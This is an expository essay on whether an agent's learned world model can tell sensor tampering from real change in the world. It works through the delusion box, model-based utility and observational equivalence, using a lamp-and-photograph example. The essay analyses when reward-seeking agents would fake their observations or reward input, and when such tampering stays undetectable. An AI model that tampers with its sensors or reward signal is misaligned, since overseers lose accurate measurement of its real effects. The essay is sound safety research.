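# Whether a world model learned from an agent's own sensors can tell sensor tampering from real change

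## Sensors, hidden states and the delusion box

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives information about the results, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Designers want the reward to track some fact about the world, such as whether a floor is clean or a parcel is at the right door. But the agent can observe the world only through cameras, position receivers and similar devices, and in practice the reward often depends on their readings. A cleaning robot can therefore get reward by removing dirt or by covering its dirt sensor. Covering the sensor is an example of sensor tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center, uses the same term. Its motivating example is a sequence of actions that makes the cameras show happy people regardless of what is really happening.

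Traditional models of rational action don't allow for an agent tampering with its own sensors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that these models place the agent outside its environment and connect the two through well-defined input and output channels. A real agent is part of the environment it acts on, and so is its camera, so the agent can move the camera, cover it or put something in front of it.

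A remedy that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 rewards the agent for the state of the world as its learned model represents it, instead of for its sensor readings. But the model learns from the same sensors the agent can tamper with. The remedy works only if the model still distinguishes a change in the world from a change in the readings, and it is far from obvious when a model would do so.

### A lamp, a camera and a button

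Suppose a camera watches a lamp that is currently dark and delivers one picture per time step, either bright or dark. The agent has three actions: *repair*, *press* and *release*. *Press* pushes a button that always makes the picture bright, and there are two hypotheses about how. Hypothesis W (for "world") is that the button lights the lamp. Hypothesis S (for "sensor") is that the button slides a photograph of a lit lamp in front of the lens while the lamp stays dark. S is true, but the agent does not know this at the start.

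| Action | Under W | Under S (the truth) |
|---|---|---|
| *Repair* | lights the lamp with probability 0.8 | lights the lamp with probability 0.8 |
| *Press* | lights the lamp; the picture is bright | slides the photograph before the lens; the picture is bright, the lamp still dark |
| *Release* | does nothing; the lamp then stays lit with probability 0.9 | withdraws the photograph; the picture shows the lamp again |

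An *observation* is what the agent's sensors deliver at one time step (in the example, a single picture). The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The *hidden state* sₜ is the underlying condition of the world and the sensors. In the example, it consists of whether the lamp is lit, whether the photograph is in front of the lens, and which of W and S holds.

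The *observation map* g is the function that takes a hidden state to an observation, oₜ = g(sₜ). For the lamp, g gives "bright" if the lamp is lit or the photograph is in place, and "dark" otherwise. Three of the four combinations of lamp and photograph therefore give the same bright picture. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call g the mixing function, which suits this example because g combines several facts into one reading.

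A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. Many world models contain an *encoder*, which turns observations into *latent variables*, internal quantities that the model infers from observations and actions. Zhu warns against treating latent variables as the model's copy of the environment's hidden state. The model constructs them from the history, and they need not match the hidden state one to one. In an extreme case Zhu gives, an encoder maps every history to the same constant, so its own next output is perfectly predictable but carries no information.

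The last of the basic terms is the *belief state*, the model's summary of the whole history, from which it predicts future observations. In the ideal case it is a probability for each possible hidden state, and Bayes' rule gives the update:

p(sₜ | hₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) · Σ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) p(sₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁), with the sum running over all values of sₜ₋₁.

The sum updates the old belief to account for the effects of the latest action. The factor in front then raises the weight of states that make the new observation likely. After *press* and a bright picture, a belief state can divide its probability between "lamp lit" and "lamp dark, photograph in place". No single picture can represent this split. Trained networks only approximate a belief state. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a "belief-like" state that an encoder infers from the history, and in a network this state is a list of unlabeled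 numbers.

### What counts as tampering

*Sensor tampering* is an action that changes what the sensors report about a part of the world without making the corresponding change in that part. Under S, *press* is tampering. Under W, pressing the same button in the same way is followed by the same bright picture, but the change is real because the lamp comes on. Whether an action is tampering therefore depends on its effect on the hidden state, not on the action or the observation alone.

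Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give a more formal version in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They write the observation as O(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ holds the features of the world that matter for the task and Θₜ describes how those features appear in the observation. An agent tampers if it pushes Θₜ outside an intended range. They allow a range because some variation is harmless. For example, an agent that turns its head changes how the world appears in its camera.

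The restriction to features that matter for the task depends on a decision by the designer. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a camera with a photograph in front of it still works perfectly, since it shows whatever is in front of it. In the lamp example, the photograph is part of the hidden state, and it breaks the link between the lamp and the camera's picture without changing the observation map g. Nothing in the optics makes the lamp, rather than the photograph, the thing to measure. The designer decides that, and a model that learns only from pictures and actions has no access to that decision.

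Sensor noise can produce the same false reading as tampering. Zhu separates chance in how the state evolves from chance in the measurement. A lamp burning out by itself is chance in the state (the missing 0.1 under W), and a flicker in the camera's electronics is chance in the measurement. If flickers are independent, averaging many readings or adding a second camera will mostly remove their effect. Tampering does not average out, because the agent's choices push the readings in one direction and may push all of them at once.

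*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents datasets built around that last possibility. In one dataset, short programs describe a vault with a diamond in it and three measurements of the contents: the greatest shine, the greatest hardness and the printed description. In one example, the diamond is gone, but all three measurements are positive because a rock of equal hardness remains and rewritten code makes the vault return a diamond's shine and name. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, to distinguish it from a real positive, where the diamond is there.

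An agent can also change its reward function, which is the rule, usually a piece of software, that converts information into reward. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with this rule and tampering with its input as two problems with separate solutions. In their hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to be at its destination. An agent tampers with the rule if it installs an update that makes the rule always return the maximum reward. In the lamp example, the photograph doesn't change the rule "one point for a bright picture". Even a flawless world model can't make the reward reliable if the agent can rewrite how the reward is computed from it.

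The word "wireheading" is used on both sides of this distinction, which is a reason to use it sparingly. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tie it to tampering with the observation channel, whereas Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, uses it for an action that resets an agent's internal "needs", from which the reward function computes a bonus. By the definitions of Everitt and colleagues, that is input tampering, even though the input is inside the agent. Metoyer also distinguishes wireheading from "farming", in which the agent repeatedly drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up earns a reward. In farming, the key really does move and every reading is correct, so the fault lies in what the designer chose to reward.

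### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) model input tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a *delusion box*, which every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. The box applies a function d from observations to observations, so if the inner environment produces oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ). Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program for the box that sets d and an ordinary action for the inner environment.

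At first d is the identity function, so the box changes nothing. If the agent sets d to always output *bright*, it sees a bright picture for as long as it keeps that setting. The button under S is a crude delusion box with two settings: *press* selects the constant function, and *release* restores the identity.

To examine which agents would use such a device, Ring and Orseau consider idealised agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that treats every computable environment as possible and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Their first agent maximises reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. Let P be the probability it assigns to a delusion box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it can expect without using one, scaled so that constant full reward has value 1.

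- If the agent programs the box to output reward 1, it collects 1 whenever the box exists. The value of using the box is therefore at least P.
- If it leaves the box alone, its value is at most P·r̄ + (1 − P)·1. The final 1 is a concession: honest conduct gets full reward in every world without a box.

Using the box is better once P exceeds 1 − P(1 − r̄), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r̄). The threshold is about 0.83 when the honest average r̄ is 0.8, and about 0.67 when it is 0.5. Both bounds favour honest work over the box, so the agent switches no later than this threshold and perhaps much earlier. Exploration can push P towards 1, because the box exists and the agent can try it, while the honest average stays below 1 wherever honest work sometimes fails.

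The argument holds even if the agent is right about the world. The reward is only one part of the observation, so the box can overwrite the reward and let everything else through. Ring and Orseau note that this agent still receives information from the world. An agent may have an excellent world model, represent the lamp as dark, and press the button anyway, because the reward comes from the picture. Everitt and colleagues observe that the incentive to tamper is somewhat weaker when the reward and the agent's information come from the same reading, because the agent may need the information that tampering would destroy.

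Two more of the four agent types use the box. The goal-seeking agent has a goal defined on its observations, and the value of reaching it halves with each step. If a single fake observation satisfies the goal and reaching it without the box takes five steps, the agent does better by using the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁴, or one in sixteen. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to emit a sequence it can predict. Unlike the reward-maximiser, both agents blind themselves, because they have to replace their observations and not just the reward signal.

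The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility rises as its history rules out more of the environments it had considered possible. Observations that the agent writes itself rule out very little, so the delusion box is a poor source of utility, and Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use it consistently. Its utility also depends only on its history, so scoring observations is not enough to produce tampering. The observations that the agent can manufacture must also score well. A knowledge-seeking agent is of little use to someone who wants a lamp lit, however, because its utility does not reward lighting the lamp.

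Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than "theorems" and "proofs". They assume, rather than derive, that the agent has explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect, but do not show, that the learning version would behave similarly. For the reward-maximiser, the gap between argument and proof seems minor because the inequality is simple and the bounds are generous.

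Metoyer trained agents on a small key-and-door task. Agents given the action that resets their needs learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet the reward did not favour giving up the task. The bonus has a ceiling, and Metoyer found in a check after the experiments that every sampled layout had a path that solved the task and earned more than that ceiling. The best course was to tamper once or twice and then solve the task. The agents failed to learn this, so the result differs from Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which concerns what an ideal agent has reason to do.

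### Four questions

Giving the agent one point when its model represents the lamp as lit, instead of when the picture is bright, could fail at any of four places.

1. *Do the data fix the distinction?* If W and S gave every possible history the same probability, given the actions, no amount of learning could separate them. For the lamp the answer turns on *release*, and on whether the agent ever chooses it.
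2. *Does training capture it?* Data may suffice in principle while the encoder throws the difference away, as the constant encoder throws away everything. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful only if different hidden states receive different latent values and the model's predictions move as the world does.
3. *Can a reward be attached to it?* The designer needs a readout, a function that computes the reward from the latent variables, and the latent variables come without names. One of them may follow the lamp and another the picture, and for as long as nobody tampers the two agree.
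4. *Does the incentive to tamper then vanish?* Even with the right readout, an agent that gives W some probability may find *press* a gamble worth taking, and it may have reason to avoid the very action that would expose the photograph.

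## Utility computed from a learned model

An *observation-based utility* scores the agent's observations, as the reward-maximiser's does in Ring and Orseau's argument. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) instead proposes a *model-based utility*, which scores the hidden state that the agent infers using its learned model. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but is confident are in the kitchen. Because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about the dogs' wellbeing and judges it from his mental model, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make that model inaccurate.

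### The two steps

The agent first infers a model from its history. The candidates are programs that take in actions and produce observations with certain probabilities, and they may contain internal variables of their own. The agent keeps the single program that best explains the history h:

λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

P(h | q) is the probability that q gives to the observations in h, given the actions, and |q| is the length of q in bits. The factor 2^(−|q|) favours short programs, since each extra bit halves a program's weight.

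In the lamp example, W (the button lights the lamp) and S (the button slides a photograph in front of the lens) are now two candidate programs. Suppose W is ten bits shorter, so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in its favor. Each time the agent presses and then releases the button, the picture goes dark again. This result has probability 1 under S but only 0.1 under W, because under W the lamp would probably have stayed lit. Three such trials improve the odds for S by a factor of 1,000, which leaves W slightly ahead, and the fourth puts S ahead. Until then the agent acts as if W were certain, because it keeps only the best program.

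The agent then computes utility from the hidden states of the chosen program, q₀. Many different sequences of hidden states may be compatible with one history. If z stands for such a sequence, the utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z), with the sum running over all z.

The agent computes expected utility by weighting the utility of each possible sequence of hidden states by its probability and adding the results. If it gets one point for a lit lamp, the sum is the probability that the lamp is lit. An agent that has settled on S expects 0.8 from *repair* and 0 from *press*, because *press* leaves the lamp dark under that model. If the point were for a bright picture instead, the same agent would expect 1 from *press* and 0.8 from *repair*. An agent that has settled on W expects 1 from *press* under either utility, so changing the utility helps only if the inferred model is right about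 the button.

The history has to include the agent's own actions. A bright picture is evidence of a lit lamp after *release* but not after *press*, so the agent needs to take into account which button it pushed. Hibbard points to the inclusion of actions when he explains why his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's, which concerns utilities defined on observations alone.

### A bit that comes back

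Hibbard gives two small examples of agents with a model-based utility. In the simpler one, the world contains a bit s and a counter that repeats every four steps. A coin flip sets s once per cycle, s keeps its value for the other three steps, and the agent's actions don't affect it. The agent's one observation bit normally shows s. The agent also has a delusion box, a switch that makes the observation bit show a value the agent picks for as long as the switch is on. At each step the agent guesses the next value of s and scores one point if it is right.

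The agent learns its model during a training period, in which it also tries the box. Suppose s has just changed from 0 to 1.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delusion box | off | on, set to 0 | on, set to 0 | off |
| Observation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At step 4 the observation returns to 1. The observation bit can't have stored this value, because it was 0 for the two steps before. A model in which the box writes its 0 into the world predicts a 0 at step 4, so it fails the first trial. A model in which the bit comes back at random has an even chance of passing one trial, but only about one chance in a million of passing twenty. The model that fits has another variable, besides the observation, that keeps its value while the box is on. In the lamp example, *release* gives the agent the same kind of evidence.

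After training, the agent switches to its mature utility. The designer wrote this before the agent had learned anything and therefore had to refer to the bit by a description, "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent matches to s in its model. The two policies that Hibbard compares then have these values:

- With the box off, the agent has just seen s, and on three steps out of four s keeps its value, so the guess is right. On the remaining step a coin flip decides and the guess is right half the time. The average is (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.
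- With the box always on, the agent never sees s. Every guess is right with probability 0.5, and so the average is 0.5.

The figure of 0.875 depends on the agent seeing the current bit before it guesses the next one. In Hibbard's notation, each action comes before the observation of the same step. If that order is followed strictly, the agent's information is two steps old and the average drops to 0.75, which still leaves the honest agent well ahead.

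Under a third policy, the agent looks at s once, right after each coin flip, and leaves the box on for the other three steps. It then knows s until the next flip and scores the same as an agent that never touches the box. The agent therefore has a reason to look once per round, but not to leave the box off the rest of the time.

### The seven-step cycle and Proposition 3

Hibbard's other example doesn't have this gap, because every step has a random element. The hidden state is three bits, s, r and v. At each step r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is the exclusive-or of the old r and v (1 if exactly one of them is 1), except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v, or two values of its own choice if it turns the box on. It scores a point when its guess matches r, which it can't see.

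Unless a chance flip occurs, the visible pair (s, v) normally runs through a seven-step cycle. The pair (1, 0) appears twice in this cycle, followed once by (0, 0) and once by (1, 1), so the two visible bits can't be the whole state. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes without losing count, so something behind the box must have kept the count.

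Hibbard argues that the shortest program that fits these data has three hidden bits and exactly the rules above. To support this, he wrote a short program that tests 1,458 candidates, each consisting of one rule with two inputs, two rules that copy a bit, and a starting value for r. Only two reproduce the cycle, and they differ only in the order of r and v in the exclusive-or.

His Proposition 3 states that an agent with this model and this utility will not turn the box on. The agent's expected score is the probability of whichever value of r it considers more likely. With the box on, it no longer sees s and v, so its estimate of r gets worse and the expected score falls.

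A later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), gives the score as 0.99 with the box off and 0.5 with the box on. Under the equations, the honest agent scores slightly higher than 0.99. Since r is the previous value of s, an agent that saw the last observation knows r for certain, and 0.99 is the score after one blind step. Accuracy falls slowly as blind steps accumulate, and after a hundred in a row the agent would still guess right about 66 percent of the time. Each blind step therefore causes only a small loss, but this is enough to prove the proposition because the box brings this agent no benefit that could outweigh it.

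### Why the agent would keep watching

Hibbard draws a general argument from the proof. To maximise its utility, the agent has to sharpen the probabilities in the sum by estimating the hidden state more accurately, and it needs untampered observations to do that.

This is correct for an agent that scores points for accurate guesses, as the agents in both of his examples do. In both examples the environment is independent of the agent's actions, which he chose in the seven-step one to keep the mathematics simple. Both agents can only forecast, so accurate knowledge is what earns them points.

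An agent that gets a point for a lit lamp, by contrast, benefits from sharper estimates only if they improve its choices. Suppose it thinks the lamp is lit with probability 0.5. Looking at the lamp will move this probability to 1 or 0, but the average of the two is still 0.5, so looking helps only if the agent can then act better. Suppose also that a repair deducts 0.3 points and works with probability 0.8. Repairing without looking is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.6. Looking first and repairing only a dark lamp is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75. An agent that keeps the photograph in front of the lens therefore gives up 0.15 points. If repairs deducted nothing, it could repair without looking and give up nothing.

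Hibbard concedes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything that follows, so its utility no longer gives it a reason to keep observing. In the four-step example, this already happens between coin flips. He answers in the 2015 book that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can ever predict it perfectly. That may well be true, but it shows only that observations keep some value. Whether that value is enough to prevent tampering depends on what the agent would gain by tampering. Suppose the agent in the seven-step example turns the box on at every other step. It then misses every second value of s and has to infer it through about three possible chance flips, so it loses about 0.03 points per blind step. If each blind step also saved it 0.05 points of effort, it would do better this way than by leaving the box off.

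Even in a deterministic world, though, the agent has no positive reason to use the box. It is merely indifferent. A short theorem in an appendix by Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, makes this point without any appeal to the value of information. They divide the state into an inner state š, which includes the lamp, and a delusion d, which describes what the sensors do to the incoming signal. If the utility depends on š alone, the expected utility of an action a is

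V(a) = Σ P(š | a) · u(š), with the sum running over all inner states.

The delusion d no longer appears in the formula, so the agent can't gain by changing d unless the same action also improves š. The result has a one-line proof and holds in both deterministic and random worlds. But it only covers an agent that acts once. Such an agent has no later decisions that could require information, so the theorem doesn't show that tampering would harm the agent, only that it brings no gain. Everitt and Hutter think self-delusion is unlikely without an incentive, because in most realistic cases it takes deliberate effort that the agent could have spent on something else.

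They also show that the condition on the utility is necessary. A designer could define a utility on the full state that equals the reward signal after the delusion has altered it. This utility is highest in states where the signal is stuck at its maximum, so the agent would tamper just as a reward-maximiser does. Scoring the model's hidden state is therefore not enough, because that state includes the sensors. The utility has to ignore, or nearly ignore, the part that describes them. If the delusion can shift the utility of a state by at most ε, it can shift the expected utility of an action by at most ε. According to a footnote, Hibbard told them that his functions are different in spirit from theirs. They reply that a similar argument seems to apply to both kinds. This looks right for his two examples, where the score depends on a guess and a bit behind the box.

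### What the examples presuppose

Hibbard names it as a limitation of his paper that he demonstrates the approach by examples and doesn't prove that some broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. Both examples rest on the same premises:

- The agent can switch the box off again, and the world behind it has carried on undisturbed. Tampering that the agent can't undo would leave no such evidence.
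- The agent tries the box during the training period, before its mature utility gives it any stake in the result.
- The agent finds the shortest program that fits its history.
- The designer's verbal description matches exactly one variable in the learned model. If it matches none or several, the agent doesn't know what to maximise, and for this reason Hibbard says that the approach won't work in arbitrary environments.

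The search for the shortest program is the least realistic of these as it stands. In 2012 Hibbard knew of no algorithm for finding the best program, but his 2015 book gives one for programs with finite memory. A program that lists the observations in a history reproduces them with certainty, and no longer program can beat it, so the agent needs to check only programs up to that length. But the number of these programs grows exponentially with the length of the history, and Hibbard calls the procedure impractical. A real agent would have to use an approximation, and neither example shows how small errors in the approximation would affect the agent's behaviour.

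The best program may be wrong. If the chance flips of s happened to coincide with the steps on which the agent guessed 1, the agent might learn a model in which its guesses affect s. Hibbard admits that infinitely many such coincidences are possible and relies on their being improbable. His book strengthens the argument by showing that, for any small error probability, all but a finite number of rival programs can be ruled out. A rival loses to the true program in the long run if some average over the history reliably settles at a different value under the rival than under the true program. This is a good reason to expect that a long and varied history will remove accidental errors.

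Another difficulty is that the utility depends on a model that keeps changing. Hibbard proves that an agent won't replace its own utility function, provided that its discount rate is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Under these conditions, the agent won't give itself a utility that makes delusion attractive. But an early model and any utility computed from it are only approximations, and both need updating as more data come in. In the book, Hibbard points out that an agent maximising its current utility may act to remove these updates from its own design, since a future self with a revised utility would pursue something else. He deals with this by changing the agent's architecture, for example by having one agent learn the model without acting and another act on the result.

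### The reply about bad models

An agent that computes utility from a learned model might still delude itself if the model is inaccurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) grants that the approach requires an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models will cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. The 2015 book repeats the argument.

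This answer is reasonable for generally poor models, whose mistakes would show up early and in many places, but it is less convincing for a model that is wrong about only one thing. An agent that believes W can be right about pistols, hair dryers and every picture it has ever received. If it presses the button and never releases it, none of its predictions will fail, and it will collect a full point of model-based utility at every step while the lamp stays dark.

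In this case more trials would help, because *release* exposes the photograph. But Hibbard's book also describes a case where no trial helps. If some program is shorter than the true one and gives every possible history the same probability as the true one does, the agent will never select the true program, however long its history grows.

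## When tampering and real change produce the same data

Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they give every possible history the same probability, given the actions. Hibbard's true program and its shorter rival are an example, and his agent isn't the only learner that can't tell such models apart. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give the calculation for a Bayesian learner. Let L(h) and L′(h) be the probabilities that models M and M′ give to the observations in h, given the actions in h. If the learner starts with weights w and w′ on the two models, its odds after h are

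w · L(h) / (w′ · L′(h)).

Equivalent models assign the same likelihood to the history h, so L(h) and L′(h) cancel in the posterior odds, leaving the prior odds w/w′. The learner therefore has the same odds after a million steps as at the start.

A learner that doesn't use Bayes' rule can't do better. Any learning method, however much computing power it has, turns a history into an answer, perhaps using random numbers. If M and M′ produce the same histories with the same probabilities, the method also gives each answer with the same probability under both. If it answers "M" with probability p, it is right with probability p when M is true and 1 − p when M′ is true, so it can't be right more than half the time in both cases.

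Models that predict the same observations can describe quite different worlds. The standard formalism here is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them under each action, and the probabilities of each observation in each state. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs two POMDPs with different hidden dynamics that produce the same distribution of observations whatever the agent does.

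### Pressing without releasing

In the lamp example, W (the button lights the lamp) and S (the button slides a photograph in front of the lens) are not equivalent, because an agent can tell them apart by using *release*. But an agent that only ever presses cannot distinguish them. Murjani and Patel therefore define a weaker relation, equivalence under a policy (a rule for choosing actions), which holds if the two models agree on every history that the policy can generate. The odds between the models then stay fixed for as long as the agent follows that policy.

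Suppose the lamp is dark at the start and the agent gives W a probability of 0.9.

| What happens next | Probability under W | Probability under S | P(W) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Press*, bright picture, any number of times | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| *Release*, dark picture | 0.1 | 1 | 9/19, about 0.47 |
| *Press*, bright picture, then *release*, dark picture | 0.1 | 1 | 9/109, about 0.08 |

The likelihood ratio for *press* is 1, so pressing never changes the prior. One *release* followed by a dark picture gives W a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and S a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the posterior probability of W is 9/19. A bright picture after *release* would prove W, since S gives it probability 0. Releasing again straight after a dark picture gives no new evidence, because a dark lamp stays dark under both hypotheses, so the agent has to press again first.

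Visiting every hidden state does not guarantee that an agent will learn the truth, as Murjani and Patel show with a small maze. One model stores a cue, left or right, that appears at the first step, and the other has no memory. If the agent waits, both models predict a fair coin flip. If it runs to the end of the corridor, the model with memory predicts the cue again, while the other still predicts a coin flip. An agent that always waits reaches both of the states that store the cue, each with probability 0.5, but the odds it assigns to the two models never change. Similarly, an agent that always presses can stay behind the photograph indefinitely without finding out that there is one.

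Murjani and Patel also give an algorithm that finds the missing experiment. It checks each pair of states that the two models can reach together, one state from each model, for an action after which their predictions differ. For the lamp, it would return the pair "lamp lit" and "lamp dark, photograph in place", with the action *release*. The algorithm gave the same answer as a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. But someone has to write down both models first, so it can't find a form of tampering that nobody has thought of.

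### What the data can fix

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, describe a system entirely in terms of actions and observations. They define a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "*release*, then bright". The prediction for a test t after a history h is the probability that its observations will follow if the agent takes its actions:

P(t | h) = P(ht) / P(h),

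where ht is the history h continued by t, and all the probabilities are conditional on the actions. A *predictive state representation* is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test. Instead of probabilities for hidden states, the agent stores probabilities for the results of experiments it could run, and updates them after each step. Littman and colleagues prove that it never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states.

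For the lamp, the test "*release*, then bright" distinguishes W from S. Just after *press*, the test's probability of success is 0.9 under W and 0 under S, so an agent that gives W a probability of 0.9 predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the designer removes *release* from the available actions, the agent can no longer run this test, and all the tests that consist of presses have the same predictions under W and S.

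Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, arrange all the predictions in an infinite table, with a row for each history and a column for each test. They treat this table as the system itself and a POMDP as one way to generate it. Two models are observationally equivalent exactly when they generate the same table. Comparing their rows for the empty history is enough to check this, because the formula above gives all the other rows from that one.

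The table has an entry for "*release*, then bright" but none for "the lamp is lit". The data can settle a claim about the lamp only if some entry would differ depending on whether the claim is true. The data do set a lower limit on the number of hidden states, because Singh and colleagues prove that a POMDP with k states can't generate a table of rank greater than k. (The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others.) There is no upper limit, since a modeller can always add hidden states that affect no observation.

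Under some conditions, the table determines the hidden states of a finite POMDP, apart from their names. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two settings. The simpler setting requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and different mixtures of hidden states must give different mixtures of observations. The agent must also try every action after every observation, every state must recur, and no action may blur the differences between states too much. Under these conditions, any model that fits a long enough history nearly as well as the true model has nearly the true probabilities, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the history's length.

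The lamp has more hidden states than observations, so it falls in the harder setting. For this setting, Zhang and colleagues use sequences of observations, but they still require that no two hidden states produce the same distribution of observations at a single step. They show that recovery can be impossible without this requirement. Tampering violates it almost by definition, since a lit lamp and a dark lamp behind a photograph both always give a bright picture. The guarantee is therefore missing where a designer worried about tampering would most want it. W and S may still be separable, because choosing between two given models is easier than recovering an unknown one.

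### Three cases of tampering

If the agent can undo the tampering, as it can with *release* or with Hibbard's reversible box, it can compare what it sees with and without the tampering. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent collects diamonds and can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake clears the lens. A model that learns to predict observations therefore needs to keep track of the real diamonds while the fakes cover them, so that it can predict what the agent will see when the lens clears.

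Now suppose that *press* glues the photograph to the lens for good and *release* does nothing under either hypothesis. The agent can no longer look behind the photograph, but the tampering makes the picture too steady. Under W, the lamp goes out with probability 0.1 at each *release*, whereas a photograph of a lit lamp never goes dark. Each bright picture after *release* therefore multiplies the odds for W by 0.9. After 21 in a row, P(W) has fallen from 0.9 to just under 0.5. An agent that presses at every step misses this evidence, because under W each press would relight the lamp.

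We can remove the side effect by replacing the photograph with a film that goes dark with probability 0.1 at each *release*, brightens at each *press*, and copies the lamp's response to *repair*. W and S then assign the same probability to every history. The tampering is now permanent and perfect, and the argument about equivalent models applies fully.

The models are equivalent only if the film matches the lamp's response to every sequence of actions, including those the agent never tries, and no other sensor could ever register a difference. Most physical tampering probably falls short of this, but a small flaw may be of little use to the agent. If the film goes dark with probability 0.101 instead of 0.1, the models are no longer equivalent, but an agent with a prior of 0.9 on W needs about 400,000 releases from a bright picture, on average, before the evidence outweighs that prior. Zhang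 and colleagues prove that the problem can be much worse, because for some POMDPs that meet nearly all their conditions, the number of observations needed to learn the model grows exponentially with the number of hidden states.

### What a prediction-trained model has reason to keep

The model may discard evidence about the lamp that was in its history. According to Everitt and colleagues, training a model to predict future observations gives it an incentive to represent progress on the task in its belief state only if some possible future observation reveals that progress.

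If the camera in the glued-photograph example caught the photograph's edge sliding into place, the agent knows that S is true. The lamp behind the photograph is lit with probability 0.8 if the agent then chooses *repair*, and is dark if it does nothing. Every future picture is bright in both cases, so the two histories have identical rows in Singh and colleagues' table, and a predictive state representation assigns them the same state. No readout can recover from that state whether the agent repaired the lamp.

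An ideal belief state would keep the 0.8, but only because somebody had included the lamp among the hidden states. A network that learns its own latent variables by reducing its prediction errors gains nothing by storing this number. The network might still store it for a while or by accident, so the condition doesn't prove that the information is lost. But once no observation depends on the lamp, a designer who wants it in the model can't rely on training for prediction to put it there.

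### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When two models fit the data equally well, a learner can still prefer the simpler one, as Hibbard's agent does. More data can overcome that preference only if the models make different predictions. If W and its rival are equivalent and the odds for W start at 1,024 to 1, they stay there however much data the learner collects.

A simplicity prior often gives the right answer. A program for the perfect film has to describe both the film's imitation of a lamp and a real lamp that doesn't affect any picture, whereas W has to describe only the lamp. If nobody has tampered with the camera, the prior correctly favours W over this program and over many other hypotheses about hidden projectors.

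Simplicity can also favour the tampering hypothesis, S, when it is true. Suppose a clock on the wall behind the lamp appears stopped at three in the picture after every press. If the real-change hypothesis, W, includes a rule for the clock, an agent that only presses the button can't separate W from S by their predictions. But S explains both the lamp and the clock with one photograph, while W requires a button that lights the lamp, sets the clock to three and stops it.

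But if the perfect film really exists, the preference for short programs selects W, and no later observation will correct the mistake. This preference gives less protection against more skilful tampering, because a good fake follows the same simple rules as the real thing.

Program length also depends on the programming language. S may be the shorter program in a language with a built-in instruction for showing a stored picture. Switching between general-purpose languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. The data eventually outweigh this difference if the models make different predictions, but not if the models are equivalent, so a designer who chooses the language may also be choosing between W and S. The shortest program may not distinguish between them at all. It needs one bit that turns on after *press* and sometimes turns off again, and that bit could represent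 either a lamp or a frame of film.

A prior can draw on more than program length. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write candidate POMDPs as programs, and scores them by how well they predict the observations. The language model never sees the hidden states, but the designers give it a schema of what a state contains, such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying. The language model adds its general knowledge of how such worlds work. In grid worlds, a blocks world and MineSweeper, the method performed about as well as an earlier one that had access to the hidden states. It did worse when Six and colleagues withheld information about what the elements of the environment meant.

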